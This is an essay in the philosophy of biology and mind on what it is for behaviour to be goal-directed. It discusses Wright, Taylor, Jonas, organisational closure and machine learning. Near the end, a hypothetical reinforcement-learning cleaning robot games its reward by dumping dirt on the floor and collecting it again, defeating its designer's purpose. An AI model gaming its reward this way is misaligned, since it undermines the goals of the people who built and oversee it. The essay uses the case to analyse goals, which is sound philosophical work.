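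Pushing either flap tends to get the cat indoors, so it no longer matters that there are two flaps. Koons (1998) attributes these conditions to both Taylor and Wright, calling them the "Taylor/Wright account".

The second condition, that the behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the end, rules out most false attributions of purpose. A stone rolling down a hill tends to flatten the grass, but it does not roll because rolling flattens grass, and it would roll in much the same way over bare rock. The condition also answers the objection that any outcome can be called a goal in hindsight, since the hour at which a clock stops does not explain why its spring ran down.

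Behaviour can have a goal and fail to reach it, because behaviour that tends to bring about an end does not always do so. A falcon's dive tends to catch voles even if most dives miss, as long as the falcon catches more voles by diving than it would otherwise.

In *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), Nissen objects that Wright's explanation of animal behaviour still risks implying reverse causation. Wright's wording does raise this problem, because the tendency of a particular dive is a property of that dive, and the dive cannot have properties before it exists. Charles Taylor's wording is better because it explains the behaviour by the situation that precedes it. We can read Wright's the same way. Before the falcon moves, it is true that a dive from there would be likely to catch the vole, and that earlier dives caught other voles. Facts like these can help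 to cause the dive.

### A hunt that fails

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own web. According to *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity*, one species waits until its prey is busy wrapping up an insect, then crosses the web to attack. Even if the prey drops out of the web just before *Portia* arrives, the failed hunt meets Wright's first condition, because crossing while the prey is busy tends to lead to a capture. But *Portia* might cross as a fixed reaction to the way the web moves, whether or not this helped it to catch anything.

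Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, explains how to tell whether an animal has a goal or only a fixed reaction. His example is an animal that makes a certain movement whenever it detects a certain smell. The smell usually means that a leopard is near, and the movement usually gets the animal away. To find out whether escaping is its goal, we need to observe the animal when something other than the smell indicates a leopard, and when only a different movement would work. If it still escapes, perhaps after a few trials in which it can learn, the fixed reaction does not explain its behaviour.

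Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence*, describe an experiment with *Portia* that varied which movement would work. Each spider started on a tower from which it could see two boxes. One box, chosen at random, held lures made from prey spiders, and the other held pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. The apparatus stood in a pan of water, and *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk away from them to the start of the correct walkway and then follow it. After the spider left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes.

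Each spider had one trial and no earlier experience of the apparatus. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the walkway to the box where they had seen the lures. About 133 would have done so by chance. None of them caught anything, but their choices depended on which walkway would have taken them to the prey. This is good evidence for the "because" in Wright's second condition.

A sceptic could suggest that the spider follows a fixed rule, such as taking the left-hand walkway after seeing prey on the left. An experimenter could test this by crossing the walkways, so that the one starting on the left led to the box on the right. A spider that followed the rule would then go to the leaves instead of the prey.

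Changing which behaviour brings about the end, and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour to match, is a stricter test than Wright's two conditions. Scratching a rash tends to make it itch, and people often go on scratching because it makes the rash itch. Scratching therefore meets both conditions for having itching as its goal, which is absurd. If the rash changed so that scratching soothed it and tapping made it itch, someone whose goal was to itch would switch to tapping, but a real patient would scratch until the itch had gone and then stop.

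### What the animal can detect

No animal always does what would achieve its goal. Bennett offers to prove this for any animal and any goal by arranging for the animal to get what it is after if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal will not do so unless it somehow learns of the arrangement. Bennett therefore restricts the generalisation to cases in which the animal "registers" that an action would achieve the goal. Charles Taylor similarly thought that, in the case of people and animals, the agent must see the situation as requiring the behaviour.

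A behavioural criterion is supposed to avoid relying on hidden states such as the agent's view. Bennett's restriction is easier to test because an experimenter can control what an animal has had a chance to see or smell. If *Portia* chose correctly only after seeing clearly from the tower, its choice must have depended on something it detected there.

False information is harder for Wright's account to handle, and Nissen argues that the account does not fit intentional human action. When the woman walks to the shop for milk and finds it shut, her belief that it was open seems to explain the walk, since walking to a shut shop doesn't tend to produce milk. Wright could reply that walking to the shop usually does produce milk, but this reply doesn't work for impossible goals, which Nissen also raises. No search tends to find an element between hydrogen and helium. We could say that a chemist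 searches for one because she thinks the search might work, but then we are explaining the search by her belief rather than by any tendency to succeed.

### Can we leave out the goal?

The physiologist Denis Noble published an objection to Charles Taylor in 1967. Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls that Taylor's theory seemed to allow a difference at the level of behaviour with no corresponding difference at a lower, physical level. As a physiologist, he found such a gap hard to accept. If there is no gap, we can apparently restate any law about goals without mentioning them:

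1. A situation that requires B for G is also a physical state of the animal and its surroundings. Call this state E.
2. A situation that requires some other behaviour must differ physically from E.
3. So whenever the law about goals predicts B, a law that links E to B predicts it too.

For the cat at the flap, the second law would link the pattern of light on its eyes and the state of its nerves to the contraction of certain muscles, which makes the goal seem redundant.

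Charles Taylor replied that the physical states might not form a pattern. Suppose we match each behavioural state in a series (B1, B2, B3, ...) with a neural state (E1, E2, E3, ...), leaving no gaps. Someone trying to explain the behaviour might still see no order in the E states, but find a ready explanation in the B states. Noble answered that the dispute was then about concepts, and that experiment could not settle it.

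This was a serious concession for Charles Taylor. He had treated the choice between goals and mechanisms as a question for evidence, although he thought the evidence of 1964 was insufficient to answer it. He had also believed that if laws that did not mention goals could explain all our behaviour, our ordinary words for actions would not apply to us without a change of meaning. He thought we would then be like a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits.

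D. H. Mellor accused Charles Taylor of two fallacies in 1968, and L. G. Holborow replied in 1970 that Mellor had made mistakes of his own. In *Wright and Taylor*, Minton (1975) discussed both men's theories under the name "empiricist teleology". The name suits Wright, who insisted that explaining something by its goal requires no new scientific method.

Bennett proposes a rule that makes the dispute less purely conceptual than Noble supposed. We may explain behaviour by a goal if the goal unites a class of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. If one mechanistic generalisation covers them all, or perhaps even two or three do, the mechanistic explanation takes precedence, because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

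Suppose an animal can detect leopards in five ways and escape from them in four, depending on where it is. We might need 20 laws to link each combination to a movement, but one generalisation about escaping from leopards covers them all. Unlike the 20 laws, it also predicts what the animal will do if it learns a sixth way to detect leopards. We can find out by observation whether an animal has this range of responses or just one reaction to one smell.

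The rule excludes the marble in the bowl, since a single law of mechanics covers all its movements, but it may also exclude the thermostat and the heat-seeking missile. If the missile's fins turn in proportion to the angle between its nose and the hottest thing in view, one mechanistic law covers its whole flight. Bennett could accept that attributing a goal to the missile explains nothing further. Anyone who finds that implausible has to explain how the missile differs from the marble, perhaps by pointing out that engineers chose the missile's law because it makes missiles hit aircraft.

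Noble has since become more sympathetic to Charles Taylor. He now argues that an organism as a whole constrains the random motion of its molecules, so we cannot explain what the molecules do without referring to higher levels. This may be true, but it does not show that the higher-level explanation involves a goal, since the walls of a gas cylinder also constrain the molecules inside and the cylinder has no goal.

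### What could make the "because" true

Philosophers disagree about whether Wright's "because" refers to a cause. Nahas contrasts a theory in which goals explain behaviour through causes with an "ecological" theory in which the explanation is non-causal. If the explanation is causal, the cause might lie in the history of the species, the history of the individual or how the system works now.

Hedgehogs curl up when something threatens them, partly because curling up saved their ancestors from predators. Natural selection can therefore make a hedgehog curl up because curling up tends to keep it safe. This is true even when the threat is a car and curling up is likely to get the hedgehog killed.

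Learning can do something similar within one lifetime. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in small boxes that they could open by pressing a bar or sliding a latch. As *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts, a cat that got out received a piece of fish, and over repeated trials the cats generally got out faster. Thorndike thought that successful movements became more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely without any insight by the cat.

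B. F. Skinner called behaviour that depends on its past consequences in this way "operant", and described it as essentially the field of purpose. Jumping spiders provide a more natural example. *Extended spider cognition* reports that jumping spiders that invade webs can learn to adjust their vibrations to the size of their prey. They provoke small spiders into attacking an insect that isn't there, but draw larger, more dangerous ones to the edge of the web without provoking a full attack.

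Ringen, in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, defends the claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed by Wright's standard. Porpora had criticised Wright's analysis as ambiguous in 1980, but Ringen considers the ambiguity useful because it lets Wright handle counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. Wright leaves open, for example, whether an animal presses a bar because earlier presses produced food or because this one would, though only the first can be true if the food has just run out.

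The marble is easy to exclude by its history, because nothing ever selected its rolling for the result. In *Selection by consequences*, Skinner held that such selection is a kind of causation found only in living things and the machines they make.

But a system's learning history is often consistent with more than one goal. Thorndike's cats got both freedom and fish every time they succeeded, so either could have been the goal. To find out which, we would have to separate the two, for example by letting a cat out without giving it fish and seeing whether it still worked the latch the next day.

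Explanations that appeal to a behaviour's history also have difficulty with new goals. In Kodaj's example, Steve decides to count the blades of grass in his garden, though counting grass may never have been favoured by evolution or rewarded in his own experience. Charles Taylor similarly thought that behaviourist psychology could not explain insight and improvisation.

The remaining possibility is present control. Stout (1991) argues in *The Teleological Explanation of Action* that an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever there is good reason to do. The reasons can be facts outside the agent's mind. When we say that someone waters a plant so that it will not die in a drought, he thinks we do not have to analyse this explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. He thinks we should instead analyse a person's having an intention in terms of how that person would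 behave in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations.

The experiment with *Portia* tested present control, which can account for a new goal as soon as the system has one. But because present control depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, it faces the familiar counterexamples, such as the owner who brings salmon whenever a mouse appears.

### An accidental duplicate

In 1984 the philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined a cosmic accident producing an exact physical replica of you. She concluded that the replica would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions", because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. It wouldn't even have a heart or a liver, since she defines these organs by the functions their history gives them.

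Suppose the accident instead produces a replica of a cat that is stalking a mouse. The replica also stalks the mouse and turns when the mouse turns. No experiment on their present behaviour could distinguish the two cats. The table compares them with two earlier examples.

| | Did past results help to produce the behaviour? | Does the behaviour now change with what would work? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat stalking a mouse | Yes | Yes |
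| Hedgehog curling up in front of a car | Yes | No |
| Replica of the cat | No | Yes |
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, since it rolls whichever way is down |

Most people would say that the replica is hunting and the marble is not. But neither has a goal if we require the right history, and both do if present control is enough. To separate them we need another criterion, such as Bennett's rule. One law of mechanics covers the marble's motion, whereas a cat can wait, creep, pounce or go round the other side of the sofa, and probably no single mechanistic generalisation covers all of these.

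Millikan insists on history because it allows for mistakes. A malformed heart that can't pump blood is still a heart because of what hearts were selected to do. Stout accepts that she may be right about hearts and livers, but considers the extension to mental states speculative at best. Goals also seem different from organs in this respect. Even if the replica cat's heart has no function, the cat can still fail to catch the mouse, and we can describe that failure by saying what the cat would have done if the mouse had been slower.

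Stout also argues that what someone is thinking about cannot depend on a distinction they cannot make. The same reasoning applies to goals. Imagine two kinds of mouse that look, smell and move alike, only one of which lived alongside the cat's ancestors. An appeal to evolutionary history might imply that the cat is hunting that kind and catches the other by mistake, even though nothing the cat could ever do would reflect the difference.

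History is a better guide to a system's goal than present behaviour when the system fails in every circumstance, as Ehring's bird of prey might. Even if nothing in the bird's present behaviour suggested that its goal was to kill, its ancestry could, if its ancestors survived by killing. An exact replica of the bird would have no such ancestry, so on this view the original would be failing to kill, while the replica would be succeeding in wounding.

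Anyone who relies on history also has to say when a replica acquires goals. If learning counts, the replica of the cat would start to acquire them once its own successes affected what it did. After a few weeks of catching mice, it would have the goal of catching them, even if it stalked them exactly as it had on the first day.

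## Serving another's purpose and having one's own

A torpedo's history also explains its behaviour. Engineers built it to steer towards ships because the navy wanted to sink them. But a cat gets a meal when it catches a mouse, whereas a torpedo gets nothing from hitting a ship and destroys itself. This may suggest that the purpose belongs to the navy and the torpedo only carries it out.

Nahas traces this distinction to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an *extrinsic* purpose, which its maker or user gives it. An organism seems to have an *intrinsic* purpose, because its own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction. Rosenblueth and colleagues blurred the distinction in 1943 when they called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful. The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked them for it ten years later.

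### Jonas's argument

Jonas's essay *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) accuses the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A feedback machine joins a sensor to an effector (a part that acts on the surroundings), so that what the sensor detects controls what the effector does.
2. An animal also senses and acts, but it has needs as well. It hunts because it needs food, so it matters to the animal whether the hunt succeeds.
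3. Nothing matters to a machine in this way. A torpedo is no worse off for missing.
4. A system has a purpose of its own only if it matters to that system whether the purpose is achieved.
5. So a feedback machine can serve a purpose but cannot have one.

Nahas discusses an imaginary creature, described by the psychologist Edwin Holt in 1915, that illustrates the first premise. It has a light receptor on each side, and each receptor drives the fin on the opposite side. Light on one side makes the creature turn until the light reaches the other receptor too, so it swims towards the light. Holt's definition counted this behaviour as purposive. Jonas would see only sensors and effectors, and no reason to think that reaching the light made any difference to the creature.

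Holt then added a reflex that responds to heat, which lets the creature approach something hot and bright without burning itself. This makes the second and third premises harder to apply. If a need is anything a system must have to stay intact, the creature needs to stay cool, and engineers could build a machine with the same need. If a need has to be felt, as hunger is, the reflex doesn't give the creature a need, but an observer can't directly check that an animal feels one either. Jonas seems to have had both senses in mind, since he wrote about emotion as well as an organism's dependence on its own metabolism.

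The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which a cybernetician would reject. Nahas supports a similar claim by arguing that extrinsic purposes can't be the only kind, because a purpose that comes from outside presupposes someone who already has purposes. That is right, but it shows only that something has purposes of its own, not that the torpedo has none. A thing can serve someone else's purpose and also have its own, as a sheepdog does when it herds for the farmer but also chases rabbits.

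### A weapon with the wrong target

Rosenblueth and Wiener had already argued the opposing view in 1950. They thought purpose should be "recognizable from the nature of the act", not from any study of the acting object, so it made no important difference to them whether a person or a mechanism was steering the car that chases a man.

They also pointed out that a weapon may pursue targets its designer never intended. Suppose an engineer designs a missile to chase bombers, but a design mistake makes it chase airliners instead. If the engineer's intention determined the missile's goal, we would have to say that the missile was aiming at bombers even while it followed an airliner. That would be a bad description, and it would endanger an airliner pilot who relied on it.

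Jonas could reply that the missile is just a defective tool that serves nobody's purpose, and that it doesn't matter to the missile what it hits. Both points are true, but the missile's behaviour is still directed at hitting the airliner. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblueth and Wiener were asking which outcome the behaviour is directed at, which the designer's intention does not settle. Jonas was asking whether the outcome matters to the system, and this cannot be determined from the missile's ability to follow an airliner. If a goal is only the outcome towards which behaviour is directed, the missile has a goal, but it may not have a goal of its own in Jonas's sense.

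The designer's intention seems more important in simpler cases. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their classification in 1950 to allow purposeful behaviour in passive objects, including a weighted roulette wheel. Suppose a cheat has weighted one wheel so that it tends to stop at 17, and a factory fault has given another wheel the same bias. The wheels behave identically, so on Rosenblueth and Wiener's view either both have a purpose or neither does. Most of us would say that only the first wheel has a purpose, and that the purpose is really the cheat's.

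### A system whose goal is its own upkeep

Cyberneticians did consider survival. Nahas quotes Ross Ashby, who told a conference in 1952 that an organism "has as its fundamental task keeping itself alive". But Ashby compared the organism to a ship whose dials have to stay within a certain range. Nahas objects that keeping the dials in range has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That is too strong, since a boiler can sink a ship if its pressure gets too high. A better objection is that the ship doesn't make its own boiler. Unlike a cat, it could also spend a year in dry dock with everything switched off and come out much the same.

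Several philosophers of biology have turned this difference into a criterion. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a living thing is organised so that the effects of its activity help to determine its own conditions of existence, which they call self-determination. The system's own goal is then to maintain the organisation on which its existence depends, and more specific outcomes, such as finding food, can count as goals because they contribute to this maintenance.

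The water cycle is circular, since rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and water from the sea becomes rain again, but it does not have the goal of keeping itself going. For a system to have that goal, Mossio and Bich require it to constrain itself. In their theory, a *constraint* is something that channels a process without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water. A system has *closure* if its constraints form a network in which each one depends on at least one other for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other.

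A bacterium has closure because its membrane holds its enzymes together and the enzymes speed up the reactions that make new material for the membrane. Neither would last long without the other. The water cycle lacks closure because the rain does not build the mountains that channel it.

Closure also offers another way for Wright's "because" to be true. A heart beats today partly because its earlier beats sent blood to the rest of the body, including the heart itself. So it beats because of what beating does, even if we ignore how hearts evolved. The accidental replica of a cat would therefore have goals of its own from its first moment, because it would have the same organisation as the original. The marble would not, since it stays intact whether or not it reaches the bottom of the bowl.

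The philosopher Thomas Teufel doubts that anything can maintain itself in the required sense. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, sets out Teufel's argument as a dilemma. An organism constantly replaces its parts. If we define a whole by its parts, the organism that produces the new parts is not quite the same as the organism they then compose, and we have only an ordinary case of one thing causing another. If we insist that the two are the same whole, that whole seems to cause itself. The first option looks harmless to me as everyday science but inadequate as a defence of intrinsic purpose, because it implies that the organism produces a slightly different organism rather than maintaining itself.

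A defender could answer that the same network of constraints persists even as its molecules are replaced, much as a choir can outlast all its original singers.

### How behaviour can fail

Having a goal requires a standard by which behaviour can go wrong. When a torpedo homes in on a loudspeaker, that standard seems to come from the navy, which wanted the torpedo to hit a ship.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, argue that closure provides a standard without a designer or a history of selection. Barandiaran and Rama use the heart as an example. The liver, lungs and veins all rely on the heart to pump blood, and the heart relies on them. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed by a standard that comes from what the rest of the body needs. The standard also covers rates, because the body needs the heart to pump at a speed that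 suits the circumstances. Someone who has held their breath for two minutes, for example, needs to breathe faster than someone who has been sitting quietly.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Suppose an experimenter releases a chemical that a bacterium can't digest but that its receptors can't distinguish from food. The bacterium swims to where the chemical is most concentrated and starves. If we go only by its movements, it may have reached its goal. But if its goal is to maintain itself, it has made a mistake, because it needed food.

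This is an advantage over purely behavioural accounts, under which it is hard to choose between two goals that lead to the same movements. But the advantage is limited, because the account doesn't determine which of several outcomes the bacterium's swimming is directed at. Food gives the bacterium energy, which lets it repair its membrane, which keeps it alive, and all of these outcomes contribute to its upkeep.

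### What an observer could check

An observer can test for self-maintenance by stopping a system's activity and seeing whether the system falls apart, or by damaging one part and seeing whether the others restore it. She can often do the first test from outside the system, but the second usually requires looking at the parts. Self-maintenance is therefore not a purely behavioural criterion, although it doesn't assume any beliefs or desires.

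Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a thought experiment that is easier to apply, in which we isolate something and move it to a random place in its normal environment. If it could keep going and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. If it could do so only when returned to a particular position in a larger system, it is a poor candidate.

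A human gene fails the test, because a cell copies it only when it is in the right place among the copying machinery. Most organs fail too, since a surgeon has to reconnect them to the blood supply. Meat grown in a laboratory also fails, because it needs very specific conditions and would die if left just anywhere in the laboratory. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. Beekeepers routinely move entire hives, which carry on growing and reproducing.

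The result depends on what we count as the normal environment, and Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary. Some pieces of DNA can copy themselves to other places in the genome only if related pieces supply the necessary proteins. Bourrat and Barron count them as candidates only when those proteins are present. Likewise, a newborn baby left at a random spot in its own house would not survive for long without attentive parents, so the result for the baby depends on whether we count the parents as part of its environment.

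Something that passes the test is only a candidate for having a goal. Bourrat and Barron deliberately don't decide whether any candidate really has one. They think that would require settling difficult questions about representation.

### Four test cases

| | Does its activity help to keep it in existence? | Do its parts maintain one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Doubtful |
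| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus guarding her eggs | No, she dies | Yes, until she dies |

The thermostat does well on persistence and plasticity, but it fails here because it doesn't have to run to stay intact. We can switch it off in May and find it in the same condition in October. A thermostat that did depend on its own success might still fail. Suppose its circuits would crack if the room froze, so that running the heater helped to preserve it. It would still lack closure, because its parts wouldn't build or repair one another.

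The flame is almost the opposite case. Perry denied that a flame adjusts to the wind, and a flame has no target that it holds against disturbances. But its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and makes the air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. If we snuff it out, these processes stop and it doesn't start again. If the test for having a goal of one's own were simply self-maintenance, the flame would therefore have such a goal and the thermostat would not.

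Closure might exclude the flame, because it is hard to find separate parts of a flame that maintain one another. But Mossio and Bich acknowledge that it is controversial whether self-organising systems of this kind, which persist only while energy flows through them, have a simpler form of self-determination. Anyone who thinks they do should probably accept that a candle flame has a goal to a slight degree, as some defenders of plasticity accept that the marble does.

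The account fits the bacterium best. A bacterium makes the parts it depends on, and swimming helps it find what it needs to keep making them. It satisfies the second premise of Jonas's argument if a need is something an organism can't survive without. We have no idea whether it satisfies that premise if needs have to be felt.

The octopus is a much harder case. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die around the time the eggs hatch. Until then, the mother cleans the eggs, blows water over them and drives predators away. This behaviour is very clearly goal-directed, yet it contributes nothing to her own upkeep. In that respect she resembles the torpedo, which is destroyed when it hits its target.

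We could say that the octopus maintains an organisation that lasts for many generations. This explains why guarding eggs is a goal, but the goal then seems to belong to her lineage, and she serves it much as the torpedo serves the navy. That is an uncomfortable conclusion for a theory meant to explain how animals differ from torpedoes. Bourrat and Barron avoid the problem by treating reproduction as a basic goal alongside survival. This gives the right answer about the octopus, but it requires a separate reason for including reproduction, since an animal doesn't need to reproduce to keep itself alive.

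Hill and colleagues accept that self-sacrifice is directed at a goal that does not extend the animal's life, though they note that the sacrifice might help a colony survive. They need only the weaker claim that some goals are survival goals.

### Too many systems and too few goals

The flame example suggests that self-maintenance is too weak a condition for having goals. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) makes a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction that makes it. García-Valdecasas argues that such non-living processes have no goals, even though they have the defining features of *autopoiesis*, the self-production that an earlier theory attributes to living things.

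García-Valdecasas also argues that later versions of the theory, including those based on closure, can't specify the norms that goals require. Kidneys show why this might be a problem. Someone who loses the use of one kidney can live for decades with the other. If a kidney only has to do what the body now needs to keep going, it is unclear why the damaged one counts as failing. A theory based on selection can easily explain this, because kidneys were selected because they filter blood, and the damaged one no longer does. A defender of closure could reply that the person now has less protection against further damage, but then the standard depends on how well the body would cope in other circumstances, and we would have to decide which circumstances count.

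Cuciniello raises the opposite worry, that self-maintenance explains too few goals, and distinguishes two versions of the theory. The *minimal* version concerns the upkeep of a stable organisation. Cuciniello thinks it reconciles purpose with ordinary mechanism but reduces an organism's purposes to keeping its body running.

Development is an obvious difficulty. A tadpole absorbs its tail and grows legs as it becomes a frog. If its goal were to maintain the organisation it had as a tadpole, growing up would be a kind of failure. The *regulative* version therefore allows an organism to change its own organisation in a controlled way. Cuciniello considers this version promising but doubts that it is still fully naturalistic. The more the organisation changes, the harder it is to say what the animal has been maintaining.

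Even a fully grown animal has goals that its survival does not explain. Bourrat and Barron observe that we could equally well say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the timescale. They restrict themselves to survival and reproduction to avoid this complication. But if someone asks why a cheetah has just turned left, "to catch the gazelle" is a much better answer than "to survive". And Steve's goal of counting the blades of grass in his garden is certainly his own, although his survival does not depend on it.

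One reply is that self-maintenance is a condition for having any goals of one's own but does not determine what those goals are. Steve can count grass for its own sake because he is the kind of system that can have goals. This accounts for Steve and the octopus, and it fits Bourrat and Barron's idea of a candidate. But it loses much of the account's appeal, because we would need another way to find out which goals a candidate has and when it fails to reach them.

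### Norms before mechanisms

Hill and colleagues start from the idea that the possibility of going right or wrong is integral to goal-directedness. They don't tie this possibility to consciousness or intention, and they think biologists can observe and test it.

Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A clot has to form when a vessel is damaged, and it has to be large enough to stop the bleeding without blocking the vessel. Clotting without an injury can block an artery, and a person whose blood fails to clot after an injury may bleed to death. Hill and colleagues judge actions in general by whether they are reliable, accurate, timely and effective.

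They also explain how such mistakes happen. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury reliably exposes them to. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a *marker*, a physical sign of something that may require action. The chemical fooled the bacterium because it resembled a marker for food.

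An observer can check much of this by presenting the marker without the injury, or the injury without the marker. But to call the resulting clot a mistake, she has to know that clotting is supposed to stop bleeding. Hill and colleagues describe this standard but don't explain where it comes from. This suits their aim of identifying what biologists should explain before anyone argues about the explanation. They object to using "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably because they want to study directed activity without first deciding whether the system has a goal. Their account therefore leaves Jonas's question about ownership open.

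### Goals that grow out of habits

Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to patterns of action as well as to bodies. In their view, a habit can maintain itself. They compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. The more often someone acts on a habit, the stronger its supports become in the nerves and muscles, and sometimes in the surroundings.

They don't think one habit is enough, and say an isolated habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Standards of success arise when many habits depend on one another, so that acting on one can strengthen or weaken the rest. Goals are then temporary states towards which this network of habits guides behaviour. Some goals serve others, but they don't all form a single hierarchy with survival at the top.

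This explains Steve better than bodily upkeep does. Counting, looking closely at things and finishing what he starts may all be habits that support one another, even if he had never counted grass before. It also explains how a habit can conflict with the body's needs. Smoking, for example, may be an established part of someone's way of life while damaging the lungs that way of life depends on.

Barandiaran and Rama set out three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

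1. Something starts the action in a way that relates it to a particular goal.
2. The system adjusts the action to disturbances, or switches to another way of reaching the goal.
3. The action ends in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal. The system may recognise success and move on, or it may abandon the attempt coherently. If it has not succeeded, it may also persist.

The third requirement helps to identify when a system has failed to reach a goal, because theories of plasticity include little about how attempts end. If Steve goes indoors when it gets dark and resumes counting from the same place the next morning, he was not just wandering around the lawn. If he stops for good after finding that the neighbour's dog has dug up half of it, we can also learn something about what he was trying to do from why he gave up.

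But these requirements may be too easy for a machine to meet. A thermostat starts the heater when the room is cold, adjusts to an open window and stops the heater when the room is warm enough. It lacks the network of habits, so the network has to explain why Steve's goal is his own and the thermostat's isn't. But a machine that learns might have such a network.

### Goals that machines learn

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), argues that some machines are agents because of how they learn. He compares two training methods. In *supervised learning*, a system receives examples with the correct answers, and training brings its answers closer to them. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes it act in ways that earn more reward over time.

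Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin argues that this is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential criteria for agency, but that the systems still differ in an important way. A program that labels photographs learns to give a better answer to each photograph, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns chess by reinforcement may give up a knight because doing so leads to positions from which it tends to win. Because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how outputs help later on, Butlin counts the chess program as an agent, but not the labelling program, which only produces answers.

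This is close to Wright's requirement that behaviour occur because it tends to bring about an end, and it doesn't require the machine to maintain itself. It also updates Rosenblueth and Wiener's argument about unintended targets. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a floor clean, and rewards it for every gram of dirt it picks up. The robot might learn to empty its dustbin onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again. The designer could test this by letting it choose between a floor that stays clean and one with a steady supply of dirt. If it always heads for the dirt, its goal is to collect dirt, whatever the designer intended.

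This robot is defeating its designer's purpose, so it would be odd to say that it is only carrying out that purpose. The designer chose the robot's reward, but wanting something sweet is our own goal even though we didn't choose to find sugar rewarding.

Jonas would say the comparison overlooks that sugar became rewarding because animals need energy. The robot has no such need for dirt. If it never collected another gram, its reward would fall to zero, but its motors would wear less. If a designer scrapped every robot that collected too little, the robots would depend on collecting dirt to continue existing. Their parts would still not maintain one another, so on Mossio and Bich's account they would lack a goal of their own. On Butlin's account, they could be agents even without the threat of being scrapped.

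## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

A robot can head for dirt without wanting any or believing that it will find some. Richard Taylor would therefore have denied that it has a purpose. After attacking the cyberneticians in 1950, he gave his own account of purposeful behaviour later in the same exchange. In his view, an agent behaves purposefully when:

1. it desires some outcome, whether or not it feels the desire;
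2. it believes that certain behaviour will bring the outcome about;
3. it behaves in that way as a result.

Taylor used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even though he had never thought about the chair.

This account makes failure easy to explain. The woman who walks to a shut shop wants milk and believes that the shop is open, and she can have both the desire and the belief even if there is no milk nearby. A chemist can want to find an element between hydrogen and helium, as long as she doesn't realise that none could exist.

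It also covers behaviour that is neither plastic nor persistent. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal only briefly, or give up when an action fails. Someone who tries one key in a lock and then walks away had the goal of opening the door, although she tried no other route. Okasha suggests that theorists count human actions as goal-directed because the actions come from a conscious representation of the goal, not because they closely resemble temperature regulation. This is a serious problem for behavioural criteria, because human actions are the cases we are surest about. The small corrections that bring her hand to the keyhole from wherever it starts show only that she was trying to get the key into the lock, so a defender of behavioural criteria can't use them to show that she had the goal of opening the door.

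Taylor's account is less helpful to an observer, because almost any behaviour fits almost any desire if we can choose the belief to go with it. Scheffler's cat could be waiting for cream if it believed that cream came out of mouseholes. On Taylor's account there is a fact about what the cat is after, but we have to discover two hidden states, its desire and its belief, instead of one.

### Extending the mental case by analogy

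Few people think that a thermostat has desires, even unfelt ones. In a 1976 book that Okasha discusses, Woodfield dealt with such cases by distinguishing two concepts of having a goal. Our core concept involves wanting to achieve something, while our broader one covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting.

Woodfield's view doesn't have to specify how close the analogy with desire must be, since analogies come in degrees, but it does imply that there is something inside the system to compare with wanting. A thermostat's setting resembles a desire in that it helps to produce behaviour until the room is warm enough. But a desire is also unpleasant to frustrate and competes with other desires, which isn't true of the setting.

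Okasha describes a more sceptical possibility, that we project goals onto nature. The systems that philosophers call goal-directed have little in common inside. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its native stream. Perhaps these processes are alike only in how we react to them, treating the end of each as if someone were aiming at it. Woodfield's view, by contrast, depends on a likeness between inner states that could exist even if no one noticed it.

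### A dial instead of a desire

Other philosophers tried to explain goals by an inner state that doesn't require a mind. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, credits Edward Manier (1971) and Fred Adams (1979) with the idea that a feedback system has a goal because an internal representation of that goal governs it. Tugby adds Faber, who defended a similar view in 1986. Adams's example was a thermostat, whose dial position might represent the target temperature.

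A car's cruise control shows why it is attractive to think that the goal must be represented inside the system. If a driver sets it to 65 miles per hour and the car is doing 70, the device subtracts the actual speed from the setting, gets −5, and reduces the fuel. The subtraction requires both a reading and a setting. *The Things We Do* extends the point to animals, arguing that an organism controls what it perceives and so must have a standard to compare its perceptions with. The cruise control's setting stays at 65 even if the car then meets a hill too steep for its engine and never gets back to that speed.

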